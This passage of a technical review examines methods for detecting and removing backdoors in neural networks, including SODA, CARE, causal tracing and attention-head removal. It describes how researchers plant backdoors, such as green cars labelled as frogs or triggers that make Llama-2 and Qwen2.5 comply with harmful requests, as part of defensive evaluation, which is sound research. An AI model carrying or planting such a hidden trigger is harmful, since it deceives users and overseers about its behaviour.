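They attribute the failures to the simple features that early layers capture, which have less influence on the output. This seems plausible, since a unit that responds to a patch of green helps to recognise many classes and is unlikely to distinguish one from the others. The fixed offset may also contribute, because adding 1 to one of many thousands of early units could change the class scores too little to reveal differences between classes.

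Sun and colleagues did not run leave-one-out or SubSample on the earlier layers, so the direct comparison covers only the layer where computing the offset amounts to reading a weight.

### A retest with added images

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) compared their own detector with others, including SODA. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a model from a training service and checks whether the provider planted a backdoor. The authority knows the training data and method, so it can train its own clean and backdoored models for comparison, but SODA uses neither that knowledge nor those models.

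Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10, with the same 18-layer design that Sun and colleagues used for the green cars. They created the backdoors by adding images of things that belong to none of the ten classes, rather than relabelling some of the existing images as Sun and colleagues had. In one model, they added pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled as horses. These backdoors have no victim class, so the researchers used only SODA's result on whether each model had a backdoor and ignored the classes it identified.

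They repeated the test with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause as many errors as possible. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes. They used two strengths, allowing each colour value to change by up to 4 or 8 steps out of 255.

Berta and colleagues measured performance with Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of backdoored models flagged} + \text{share of clean models cleared} - 1 .$$

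A perfect detector has a J of 1. Guessing gives 0 on average, and flagging every model or none gives exactly 0. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the share of correct verdicts is $(J + 1)/2$. The last column gives the probability of getting at least as many verdicts right by guessing as the detector did.

| Training | SODA's J | Correct verdicts out of 28 | Probability by guessing |
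|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.07 | 15 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial, up to 4 steps | 0.14 | 16 | 0.29 |
| Adversarial, up to 8 steps | 0.64 | 23 | 0.0005 |

SODA's results were indistinguishable from guessing on standard models, which are the most relevant case for someone who downloads an ordinary classifier. The test favored SODA, because Berta and colleagues reported SODA's best result across the settings that its code repository recommends for this network and dataset, and they counted a backdoored model as detected even if SODA named the wrong target class.

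SODA's J on the original 21 models was 1. If any alarm on a backdoored model counts as correct, J was 0.64 for EX-RAY, 0.14 for leave-one-out and 0.07 for K-Arm. On the standard models in the retest, K-Arm's J was 0.36, higher than SODA's, so the new backdoors were not harder for every detector.

The difference between the backdoors may explain much of SODA's decline. To label green cars as frogs and other cars as cars, a network has to separate images that are alike in almost everything but colour. A few units with large weights to "frog" would do this efficiently, and would make the weights for "frog" unusual. Pictures of fruit already differ from pictures of horses, cars and everything else in many ways, so the network could spread the backdoor over many modest weights. Berta and colleagues also found that many backdoored models tended to assign unfamiliar images in general to the target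 class, not just the planted kind, which suggests a diffuse change. Nobody has checked the weights to confirm this explanation.

The models were also trained differently. The standard models in the retest averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 85% to 88% for the original models of the same design. SODA may also have always had a substantial false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 that went undetected because the original test included only two clean models for that dataset. J combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show which of them caused the decline.

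It is also unclear why SODA did so much better with the stronger adversarial training. Both adversarial versions used a million extra computer-generated images, so those images alone can't explain the rise from 0.14 to 0.64. Perhaps networks that can't rely on subtle cues concentrate the backdoor in fewer units, which would make the target class stand out more.

This appears to be the only test of SODA by another group. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues) compared defences against triggers such as sunglasses and tattoos but did not include SODA. Berta and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out or SubSample, so we don't know whether the offset would still beat them on backdoors made from added images.

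Finally, Berta and colleagues planted a different backdoor in each of the ten classes of every backdoored model and kept the same clean models. SODA's J was 0.14 with standard training. With the stronger adversarial training, it was 0.21, compared with 0.64 for a single backdoor. They had expected this, because SODA looks for one class that differs from the rest. If every class has a backdoor, no class necessarily stands out, so SODA might not flag the model even with perfect unit scores.

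## How do the methods fare in other tests of unit importance?

To test a score for hidden units, researchers have to know or decide which units are the right ones. Sun and colleagues used the units that stood out on triggered images. Other researchers have used the change that a known trigger causes in each unit, units they planted themselves, the damage from switching off the chosen units, or a second method's ranking. None of the other tests includes SODA's offset, but several include leave-one-out or gradients, and the choice of standard affects which method scores best.

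### When the trigger is known

Someone who planted a trigger can run every image with and without it. Iwahana and colleagues write the trigger as a change $\delta$ to the pixels, so the trigger-activated change of unit $i$ is

$$\text{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x \big[ h_i(x + \delta) - h_i(x) \big] .$$

They average over images because the same trigger tends to activate similar units on all of them. The formula requires two versions of each image, which are easy to produce for a patch but not for a semantic trigger, because a photograph of a green car has no counterpart that differs only in colour. Subtracting the average for other cars from the average for green cars would also capture every other difference between the two groups.

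Iwahana and colleagues ranked the units in the last hidden layer by this change, using triggers added to the image. They then checked how many of the top units each defence also picked. The four main existing defences choose units to prune, meaning to switch off permanently, by different rules:

- Fine-pruning picks the units that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that a backdoor uses units that ordinary images leave idle.
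- Channel Lipschitzness pruning picks channels with unusually large Lipschitz constants. This constant limits how much a channel's output can change for a given change in its input. It depends on the channel's weights, so the rule needs no images.
- Adversarial neuron pruning picks the units that are most sensitive to adversarial noise, meaning disturbances chosen to cause as many errors as possible.
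- Reconstructive neuron pruning first makes the network unlearn the clean data, then looks for the units that help to restore its clean behaviour. It prunes the ones that help least.

Iwahana and colleagues' own method looks for the smallest change $s$ to the last hidden layer that would make the network assign every clean image to class $c$. Writing $w_c$ for the list of all the units' weights to class $c$, and leaving out the biases as they do, the problem is

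$$\min_s \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_c - w_j)^\top \big( h(x) + s \big) \geq 0 \;\text{ for every other class } j \text{ and clean image } x ,$$

and the solution has the form

$$s_c = \sum_{j \neq c} \lambda_j (w_c - w_j) , \qquad \lambda_j \geq 0 .$$

The clean images affect only the numbers $\lambda_j$, which set how much each rival class counts. A unit therefore ranks highly if its weight to class $c$ is much larger than its weights to the rivals. With two classes, this ranking is the same as ranking by the gradient of the difference between the class scores. It is also close to SODA's ranking, which in this layer uses only the size of the weight to class $c$.

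This method's units overlapped strongly with the top units by trigger-activated change on all three datasets. Reconstructive neuron pruning was the most consistent of the older rules. Its overlap was high on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs when only the very top units counted, but low on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Why should weights predict what a trigger activates? Iwahana and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be inconspicuous, so the change it causes inside the network must be small as well. That is a weak argument, because a network can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in activations. Training offers a better explanation. With the usual loss, each training step on a triggered image pushes the last layer's activations in the direction

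$$\sum_{j \neq c} p_j (w_c - w_j) ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network currently gives to class $j$. This has the same form as $s_c$. Backdoor training should therefore tend to make the trigger activate units with large weights to the target class, although the earlier layers limit which activations it can actually produce.

The size of $s_c$ also revealed the target class. In all 18 backdoored models (six attacks on three datasets), the target class needed the smallest change, at least 2.35 standard deviations below the average for all classes. The cut-off for detection must be chosen carefully, because the smallest value in the clean TinyImageNet model was 2.45 standard deviations below average. Iwahana and colleagues used a cut-off of 3.5 for TinyImageNet and 2 for the other two datasets.

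### Activation is still not effect

Like Sun and colleagues' "guilty" label, trigger-activated change doesn't account for a unit's effect on the prediction unless one multiplies the change by the unit's weight to the target class.

The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as SODA's does. The rescaling that divides a unit's SODA score by ten multiplies its trigger-activated change by ten. Multiplying the change by the unit's outgoing weight would remove this problem too.

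A high overlap doesn't guarantee that a method has found the responsible units. When Iwahana and colleagues pruned the units their own method ranked highest, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 46%.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how closely a channel's activation tracks its effect in an ordinary classifier. They set each channel of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss on 50,000 images. If a channel's effect were spread evenly over the images, the 100 that activate it most would account for 0.2% of the total. On average they accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

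A channel has a larger effect on each image that activates it strongly, but most of its total effect comes from images that activate it less. The shares may understate the role of strong activation, because Oikarinen and Weng add up absolute changes, so tiny changes in either direction on thousands of images all count. For a defender, this means that a unit that responds strongly to the trigger may still have most of its effect on ordinary images.

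### Planted units

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created units with a known role. They took 156 sentences that their language models had not seen in training, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 1% of the units in the feedforward layers at random and trained only the outgoing weights of those units until the model could recite the sentence. They then used each method to select 1% of the units in every layer.

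Zero-Out, one of the five methods, is leave-one-out with the loss on the sentence as the outcome. Another averages gradients along a path from zero activation to the actual activations, much as conductance does. A third multiplies the size of a unit's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector, so it doesn't take into account which words those weights make more likely.

The remaining two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. Both learn a mask over all the units together, switching off as many as possible while still letting the model reproduce the sentence.

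The table gives the percentage of planted units that each method found.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
| Averaged gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activation | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
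| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Averaged gradients, an approximation that takes less compute than leave-one-out, did about as well here. The learned masks found roughly two to seven times as many planted units as leave-one-out.

Spreading the sentence across many units probably explains much of that gap. The smallest model has 36,864 units in its feedforward layers, so about 370 planted units jointly produce one sentence, and removing any one of them changes little. When Chang and colleagues planted the sentence in only 0.1% of the units and had each method select 0.1%, leave-one-out found 54% of the planted units in this model, close to the 56% and 59% for the masks. In GPT-2 XL the gap remained, with 14% for leave-one-out and 35% and 47% for the masks. Activation did not always rank last. With 0.1% of units planted in the smaller Pythia model, it found 22% of them, compared with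 18% for gradients and 17% for leave-one-out.

This is a better standard than activation, but it doesn't quite identify the units responsible for the sentence. Training may have barely changed some of the planted units, and untouched units may supply the sentence's grammar and common words. A method that measured causal effects perfectly could therefore score below 100%.

All five methods also used the planted sentence, which is like having triggered inputs. The results don't show how well any of them would work on clean inputs, where the responsible units may be inactive. The models are also small and old by current standards.

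*MIB* includes a later test with planted connections instead of units. It trains a language model to use a known set of connections between its components to work out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. The score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen planted connection above a randomly chosen unplanted one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| How the method scores a connection | Score |
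|---|---|
| Real intervention, with values from an altered input | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate of the same intervention | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, with average values | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, with optimal constants | 0.77 |
| Gradients averaged over several steps, two versions | 0.71 and 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| Similarity of activations, with no intervention | 0.71 |
| Random ranking, average of three | 0.44 |

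The real intervention did worse than guessing, while gradient estimates of the same quantity did well. *MIB* suggests that the real intervention may have done badly because it used fewer examples, which its long running time made necessary, and tested each connection separately. Neither reason is convincing, because too few examples would add noise and pull the score towards 0.5, not below it, and the gradient estimates also treat each connection separately.

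Reversing the real intervention's ranking would give 0.72, similar to the other methods' results. Perhaps the planted connections mostly received scores of the wrong sign, but nobody has shown this.

One model is too little evidence to conclude that gradients find responsible parts better than the interventions they approximate. The random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5, so chance can move these scores by several hundredths, and the differences between 0.71 and 0.81 may be due to chance too.

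### Masking the chosen units

When the truly important units aren't known, the usual test is to mask (switch off) the chosen units and measure how much performance drops. Ahmad and colleagues did this with four image classifiers and ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they ranked the units by the effect of weakening or cutting their outgoing connections. They then masked a growing share of the top units in each layer and measured accuracy on that class, using images that weren't used for the ranking. Accuracy fell sharply before they had masked 20% of the critical units, especially in the smaller networks.

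The result confirms that these units matter, but the test didn't compare them with randomly chosen units or with units ranked highly by another method. Masking the units picked by a simpler score might have reduced accuracy as much. Accuracy on the masked class alone also can't show whether the units matter for only that class or for every class.

A more basic problem is that Ahmad and colleagues chose and tested the units in nearly the same way. Suppose a test switches off one unit and measures the drop in the class score. That drop is the unit's leave-one-out score, so no other method can win on the same images. In the last hidden layer the same is true of groups, because masking a set $S$ lowers the class score by

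$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i \bar h_i ,$$

and the units with the highest leave-one-out scores make this sum as large as possible. Another method can win only if the test uses different images or a different outcome, or if the units interact in later layers.

In the earlier example with units A, B and C, a masking test on clean images would give leave-one-out a high score for choosing B, although the trigger uses A. On triggered images, the test gives the right answer. A test that added 1 to each chosen unit would be just as biased towards SODA, and would give it a high score for choosing C.

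Masking is still the right test for someone who intends to prune, as long as the test images contain the behaviour to be removed.

*MIB* gives an idea of how large the advantage can be. Its main test keeps the chosen connections, gives all the others the values they would have on an altered input, and measures how far the model's behaviour moves from normal. The score is averaged over sets of different sizes, and 0 is best. In GPT-2, gradient estimates based on the same kind of replacement scored 0.03, while those based on averages or optimal constants scored 0.29 and 0.30. *MIB* describes this as expected, because the first method resembles the test more closely. On the planted connections, which the benchmark scores without masking anything, the first method lost this advantage and came slightly behind the other two, with 0.73 against 0.78 and 0.77. The comparison between the two tests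 is rough because the models differ.

Chang and colleagues tested the methods on texts that language models had memorised during their original training, 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. They switched off the units chosen for one text and checked whether the model forgot it. They also checked whether the model still remembered the other texts, a control that Ahmad and colleagues' masking test lacks. In the largest model, masking the 0.5% of units that Hard Concrete chose made the model forget 58% of the words and word parts it had memorised in the target text. But every method also damaged the memory of other texts, so the chosen units were not specific to one text.

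The five methods ranked in the same overall order as in the test with planted units. This partly answers the objection that masking tests favour masking methods, since the planted units are a standard that doesn't depend on masking. Leave-one-out also switches units off, but it did much worse than the learned masks on most of the planted tests. The masks' advantage therefore seems to come from considering many units together.

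### Do different rankings pick the same units?

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between two very different methods is good evidence that they have found a responsible unit. The study used five recent language models. Each prompt contained a website's name and its IP address (the number that identifies a computer on a network), and the model had to copy out one of them. The researchers first narrowed the search to one to nine attention heads per model, whose removal hurt performance on this task more than on three control tasks. They treated each dimension of a head's output as a unit.

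They then ranked the units in two ways. The causal ranking is leave-one-out, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the outcome. The correlational ranking changes nothing in the model. It sorts a unit's activations into eight equal-sized groups and calculates the information gain,

$$\text{IG}_i = H(Y) - \sum_{b=1}^{8} P(b) \, H(Y \mid b) ,$$

where $Y$ records whether the prompt asks for a network address or is an ordinary question, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A unit scores highly if knowing its activation makes it easy to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

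The two rankings put the same unit first in only one of the five models. In three others the top units were different dimensions of the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads. The partial agreement means less because Qwen3-8B had only one head left to search, which guaranteed agreement on the head, and Gemma-4-E2B had only two.

Kadir and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise prompts that ask for a network address, using only the activation of the top unit in the causal ranking. They compared it with a classifier that used all the selected heads, and tested both, without retraining, on 500 network records from another source and 500 trivia questions. The scores below use the same scale as for the planted connections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

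| Model | Where the two top units were | Top unit, original data | Top unit, new data | All selected heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same unit | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

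The unit that both rankings agreed on was a perfect detector on the original data but did barely better than guessing on the new data. Agreement between a causal and a correlational ranking and a perfect score on held-out examples were therefore not enough to show that this unit reliably signals the task.

A detector tests only whether activations distinguish two sets of prompts, so the drop doesn't show that the unit had stopped affecting the answers. Both sets had changed. The original ordinary prompts asked about arithmetic, vocabulary or the website's category, and the unit may have responded to something that distinguished requests for an address from those questions but not from trivia questions.

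Qwen3-8B's single selected head worked perfectly as a detector, but the unit with the largest causal effect did about as well as a random unit from the same head (0.633 on average). Kadir and colleagues take this to mean that the information is spread over most of the head's 128 dimensions.

The choice of outcome may also have contributed. The model already gave the correct answer a probability of about 99.99%, so removing one unit had little room to show an effect, and the ranking may have been mostly noise. A raw score for the answer would not have this ceiling. But Gemma-4-E2B gave its answer an equally high probability and its top unit still scored 0.969, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

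Another fault was that, before the final filtering of heads, the detectors in all five models flagged every request for a network address, even when the prompt contained no record to copy from. They were reacting to the wording of the question. The filtering fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models. The score on held-out data was 1.000 in every case, so it did not reveal the fault.

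Two causal rankings can also disagree. Kadir and colleagues searched for important heads in two ways. They first removed each head on its own. They then built up a group of removed heads, at each step adding the head whose removal did the most further damage. The first search returned 20 heads and the second at most ten, with only three to five in both sets. Removing either set did about the same amount of damage. Redundancy between heads would produce this pattern.

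## Does editing work better on units chosen by intervention?

The most direct evidence comes from CARE. Sun and colleagues ran the same repair procedure separately on the weights of the units with the highest interventional scores, units chosen by gradient, random units, and the whole network. For backdoors, the repair worked far better on the units chosen by intervention. The fairness results are harder to interpret. In language models, the location of an edit has sometimes made almost no difference.

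### How CARE searches for a repair

CARE doesn't delete units. It looks for better values for the weights of the top tenth, using particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. Each of 20 "particles" holds a complete set of candidate weights, and the search tries to minimise

$$\text{fitness} = (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{misbehaviour} + \alpha \, (1 - \text{accuracy}) .$$

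For a backdoor, the misbehaviour is the attack success rate. In each round, a particle with weights $x$ and velocity $v$ moves according to

$$v \leftarrow 0.8\, v + r_1 (p - x) + r_2 (g - x) , \qquad x \leftarrow x + v ,$$

where $p$ is the best set of weights this particle has found, $g$ is the best set any particle has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The search stops when the network meets the requirement, after ten rounds without improvement, or after 100 rounds. If accuracy has fallen by more than 3 points, CARE reports a failure, and the user should try again with a larger $\alpha$.

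Sun and colleagues describe starting every particle at the original weights with zero velocity. But then $x$, $p$ and $g$ would all be equal and no particle would ever move, so the description must be incomplete. Their program presumably adds some random variation at the start.

They kept $\alpha$ and the number of units the same for the gradient and random versions. Searching all the weights is a much larger problem, so they limited that search to the time CARE's own search took (about seven minutes for the traffic-sign network on a two-core computer). It did not converge in that time, so the last column below shows the result of a short search, and a longer one might do better.

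| Share of misbehaviour removed (%) | Intervention | Gradient | Random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, traffic signs | 100 | 2 | <1 | 39 |
| Backdoor, digits | 99 | 11 | 9 | 52 |
| Backdoor, clothing | 100 | 70 | 9 | 17 |
| Unfairness, average of six tasks | 62 | 74 | 74 | 68 |
| Aircraft safety, network NN7 | 99 | <1 | 2 | 57 |
| Aircraft safety, network NN8 | 100 | 93 | 64 | 75 |
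| Aircraft safety, network NN9 | 100 | 14 | 7 | 91 |

### Backdoors

The three backdoors used a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. CARE removed nearly all of the attack success and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The gradient version didn't reduce accuracy much either, but it mostly failed to repair the networks. The traffic-sign network still assigned 96% of triggered images to the target class.

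Why did gradients do so badly? Sun and colleagues repaired only dense layers, and each of these networks has two. If the second one computes the class scores, the hidden units in question feed directly into those scores, and CARE's formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{do}(h_i = \beta)] = \mathbb{E}[y] + w_i (\beta - \bar h_i) .$$

Averaging over the sampled values of $\beta$ ranks the units by $w_i (\bar\beta_i - \bar h_i)$, while the gradient ranks them by $w_i$ alone. CARE therefore favours units with a positive weight that are usually far below the middle of their range. A unit that is inactive on most images and very active on a few is one example, and a trigger detector would behave this way on clean images. Multiplying each gradient by $\bar\beta_i - \bar h_i$ would have produced the same ranking as CARE. So the experiment is good evidence against using plain gradients for this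 repair, but CARE may have done better because it accounts for each unit's range, not because it intervenes.

The absolute results also need some caution. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender didn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed one from the network. They appear to have added this reconstructed trigger to the test images in both the search and the final evaluation, and they don't report how often the repaired networks still responded to the original white square. This limitation applies to all four versions, so it doesn't obviously favour CARE in the comparison.

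### Fairness and safety

For fairness, editing units chosen by gradients removed 73.6% of the unfairness, compared with 61.9% for CARE, but lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. CARE lowered accuracy by 1.5 points according to the results table. The text gives 1.7%, probably the loss as a share of the original accuracy. Editing random units improved fairness as much as editing those chosen by gradients, and lowered accuracy by 11.8 points.

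A network can become perfectly fair by ignoring its inputs, since it then treats everyone the same. If fairness improves but accuracy drops sharply, the search may just have damaged the network. In the worst case, a gradient repair of a credit-scoring network lowered accuracy by 40 points and removed only 14% of the unfairness between age groups.

The comparison was also uneven in two ways. First, the two rankings used different outcomes. CARE scored units by their effect on the gap in treatment between men and women, while the other ranking used the gradient of the favourable output. A unit can strongly affect who gets credit without contributing to that gap, and changing such a unit will reduce accuracy. Ranking units by the gradient of the gap would have been a fairer test.

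The second is the choice of $\alpha$. Sun and colleagues chose it for each network after seeing how CARE performed at different values, then reused it for the other versions. Five of the six gradient repairs lost more than 3 points of accuracy, and CARE's procedure is to retry with a larger $\alpha$ when that happens. One of CARE's repairs also exceeded the limit, by 0.2 points. The gradient version might have given a better trade-off with an $\alpha$ chosen for it.

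Sun and colleagues write that gradients gave an improvement of over 90% on both NN8 and NN9, but their table of safety results lists only 14% for NN9. They note in a footnote that they fixed a bug in the sampling range for NN9 and updated the results. They probably forgot to update the text, because its averages for random units and all weights don't match the table either. If only the NN9 figures changed, the averages in the text imply that the earlier NN9 figures were about 43% for random units and 35% for all weights, while the table now lists 7% and 91%.

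The table is therefore probably correct, but the size of these changes is worrying. Fixing one sampling range apparently moved gradients from well ahead of the all-weights search to far behind it, even though the reported figures are averages of five runs. CARE's result on NN9 is close to 100%, and its lead on NN7 doesn't depend on the bug.

Sun and colleagues also compared CARE with complete repair systems, including NNRepair. On two image classifiers, NNRepair removed 19% of the attack success, compared with 99.9% for CARE. But the systems differ in how they change the weights as well as in which weights they choose, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of localisation. Vares and Johnson point out that causal repair has no widely accepted benchmark, which makes it hard to compare results across papers.

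### SODA's repairs

SODA uses a different repair procedure. Once it has identified the victim and target classes, it reconstructs up to 100 triggered images. It starts from clean images of the victim class and gradually changes their pixels to raise the target's score. It then retrains only the weights on paths through the highest-scoring units, using the reconstructed images and a small clean set. The training loss is

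$$L = L_{\text{correct}} - \alpha L_{\text{target}} .$$

The first term is low when the network gives both the clean and the reconstructed images their correct labels. The second is the loss on the reconstructed images with the target class as their label, so subtracting it makes the network less likely to assign them to that class.

Sun and colleagues report that this reduced the attack success rate from an average of 97.2% to zero in all 14 backdoored models, while accuracy fell by about 2 points on average. The largest loss was 4.9 points, on the 50-layer green-car model. One of the digit classifiers gained 2.2 points.

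They compared SODA with five other defences. The averages below are over the same 14 models.

| Method | Change in attack success rate (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | −97 | −2.0 |
| Distilling a cleaner model | −63 | −2.6 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | −45 | −1.9 |
| Retraining the last layer | −29 | −2.3 |
| Adding noise and averaging predictions | −6 | −1.7 |
| Increasing the distance between classes | −5 | −11.1 |

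None of the alternatives applied SODA's procedure to different units. Sun and colleagues replaced SODA's scores with influence estimates for detection but not for removal, and they didn't try random units or all weights either. SODA also had the advantage of access to the victim and target classes and to reconstructed images. Retraining every weight on those images might have worked just as well, so SODA's success is weak evidence that localisation helped.

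Some of the zeros are less certain than they look because they come from very few images. For both green-car models, every change the paper reports for the other defences is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the test contained only seven green cars. A model that still misclassified one green car in four would have a 13% chance of classifying all seven correctly.

### Editing facts in language models

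Research on language models has challenged the assumption that edits work best where a causal test locates the behaviour. The best-known challenge is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly. One example is the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located.

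They first located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the model's representation of the university's name, so that it no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer to make the model give a false answer, such as Sweden. They tried this at nine different layers and scored each edit by

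$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}} ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer.

If tracing shows where to edit, edit scores should be higher for facts with a larger tracing effect at the edited layer. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

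These numbers are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME worked well at almost every layer tested. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the other tested layers except the last. The last layer's score was much lower, which is probably why the choice of layer explains so much of the variation and leaves little for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues also looked for a connection using three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to removing a backdoor. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit scores on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 points. Tracing added the most in an artificial task that copied its set-up, with noise added to the name. The main result also held when they located facts by setting representations to zero, which is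 leave-one-out applied to layers. The negative result therefore counts against choosing where to edit by either method.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up a fact over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing correctly finds where the information is, but an edit doesn't have to be made there to work.

This fits with CARE's results if localisation matters more when the editing method is weak. ROME calculates a change to a whole matrix that will produce the desired answer, and it can do so at many layers. CARE's search uses 20 particles and runs for a few minutes, so it may succeed only if it starts with the right weights. Wang and Veitch (2025) provide some support for this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at random locations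 could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is located there.

These findings apply only partly to image classifiers. Hase and colleagues chose among whole layers, while CARE chose among units, and most of Hase and colleagues' edits made a model output something new. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

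### Later tests of localisation

Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Causal tracing, gradients and removing layers all pointed to similar locations, so the choice between gradients and interventions made little difference. In LLaDA, the tracing effect in each layer had a correlation of 0.98 with how well edits worked there. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers where tracing found little effect.

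*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were generally better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. The benefit was small in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Edits to Gemma 3, a model that takes images and text, succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by causal tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. The gap was larger on a finer-grained test of whether edits generalised (75.0% against 70.9%).

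All these tests measure the model's output immediately after the edit. Localisation may matter more for whether the old information can return, and *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives a reason. It distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it for the answer. Tracing the output may lead an editor to the later parts, and disabling those could leave the fact available to anyone who finds another way to extract it.

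*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that correct localisation helps. Boglioni and colleagues trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorise personal details of invented people, but let training on each group of people change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were. Existing methods for removing knowledge stopped the models from giving the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the team restricted a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it removed the details thoroughly and resisted these attacks.

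That result shows what editing could achieve with perfect localisation, under favourable conditions. The details to be forgotten and the details to be kept were stored in separate weights by design, so an edit could remove one set without changing the other. In an ordinary model, the same weights may store both. The experiment also does not show that interventional scores would find the right weights.

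### Removing attention heads

Researchers have also tried to remove backdoors from language models by finding the attention heads involved. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that removing about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. The 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the figure.

They used two models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, and planted three kinds of backdoor. One made the model put news articles in the wrong category, one made it refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and one made it comply with harmful requests. To score a head, they calculated its average output $\bar a$ on triggered inputs, copied that into a run on a clean input $x$, and measured

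$$P(y' \mid x, \text{do}(a = \bar a))^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|} ,$$

where $y'$ is the backdoor's answer and $|y'|$ is its length in tokens. Taking the root turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't automatically score lower. This is a test of sufficiency, given the rest of the model. Yu and colleagues then set the top heads to zero on triggered inputs, which tests whether they are necessary.

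The next table gives attack success rates in percent. The last two columns show a second method, which sums the average outputs of 32 heads and subtracts the total from the model's activations at one layer.

| Model and backdoor | Before | Top 8 heads removed | Top 32 heads removed | Top 32 heads subtracted | Random 32 heads subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong category | 100 | 95 | 10 | 2 | 92 |
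| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100 | 99 | 70 | 5 | 90 |
| Llama-2, harmful requests | 76 | 12 | 4 | <1 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong category | 92 | 85 | 31 | 0 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100 | 88 | 91 | 25 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 79 | 77 | 54 | 56 | 73 |

Removing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, cut the attack success rate by over 90% in only two of the six cases. In the fixed-refusal backdoor on Llama-2, a single head raised the average probability per token by about 20%, but removing the top four heads had no effect. Other heads may have compensated for their loss, or the trigger may also have worked through parts of the model other than attention.

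Subtracting the heads' average outputs worked better, and this test included a random control. The difference from random heads is large except for harmful requests in Qwen2.5, so the choice of heads matters for this method. But Yu and colleagues didn't compare these heads with ones chosen by gradient or leave-one-out, and they picked the layer with the best result in each case.

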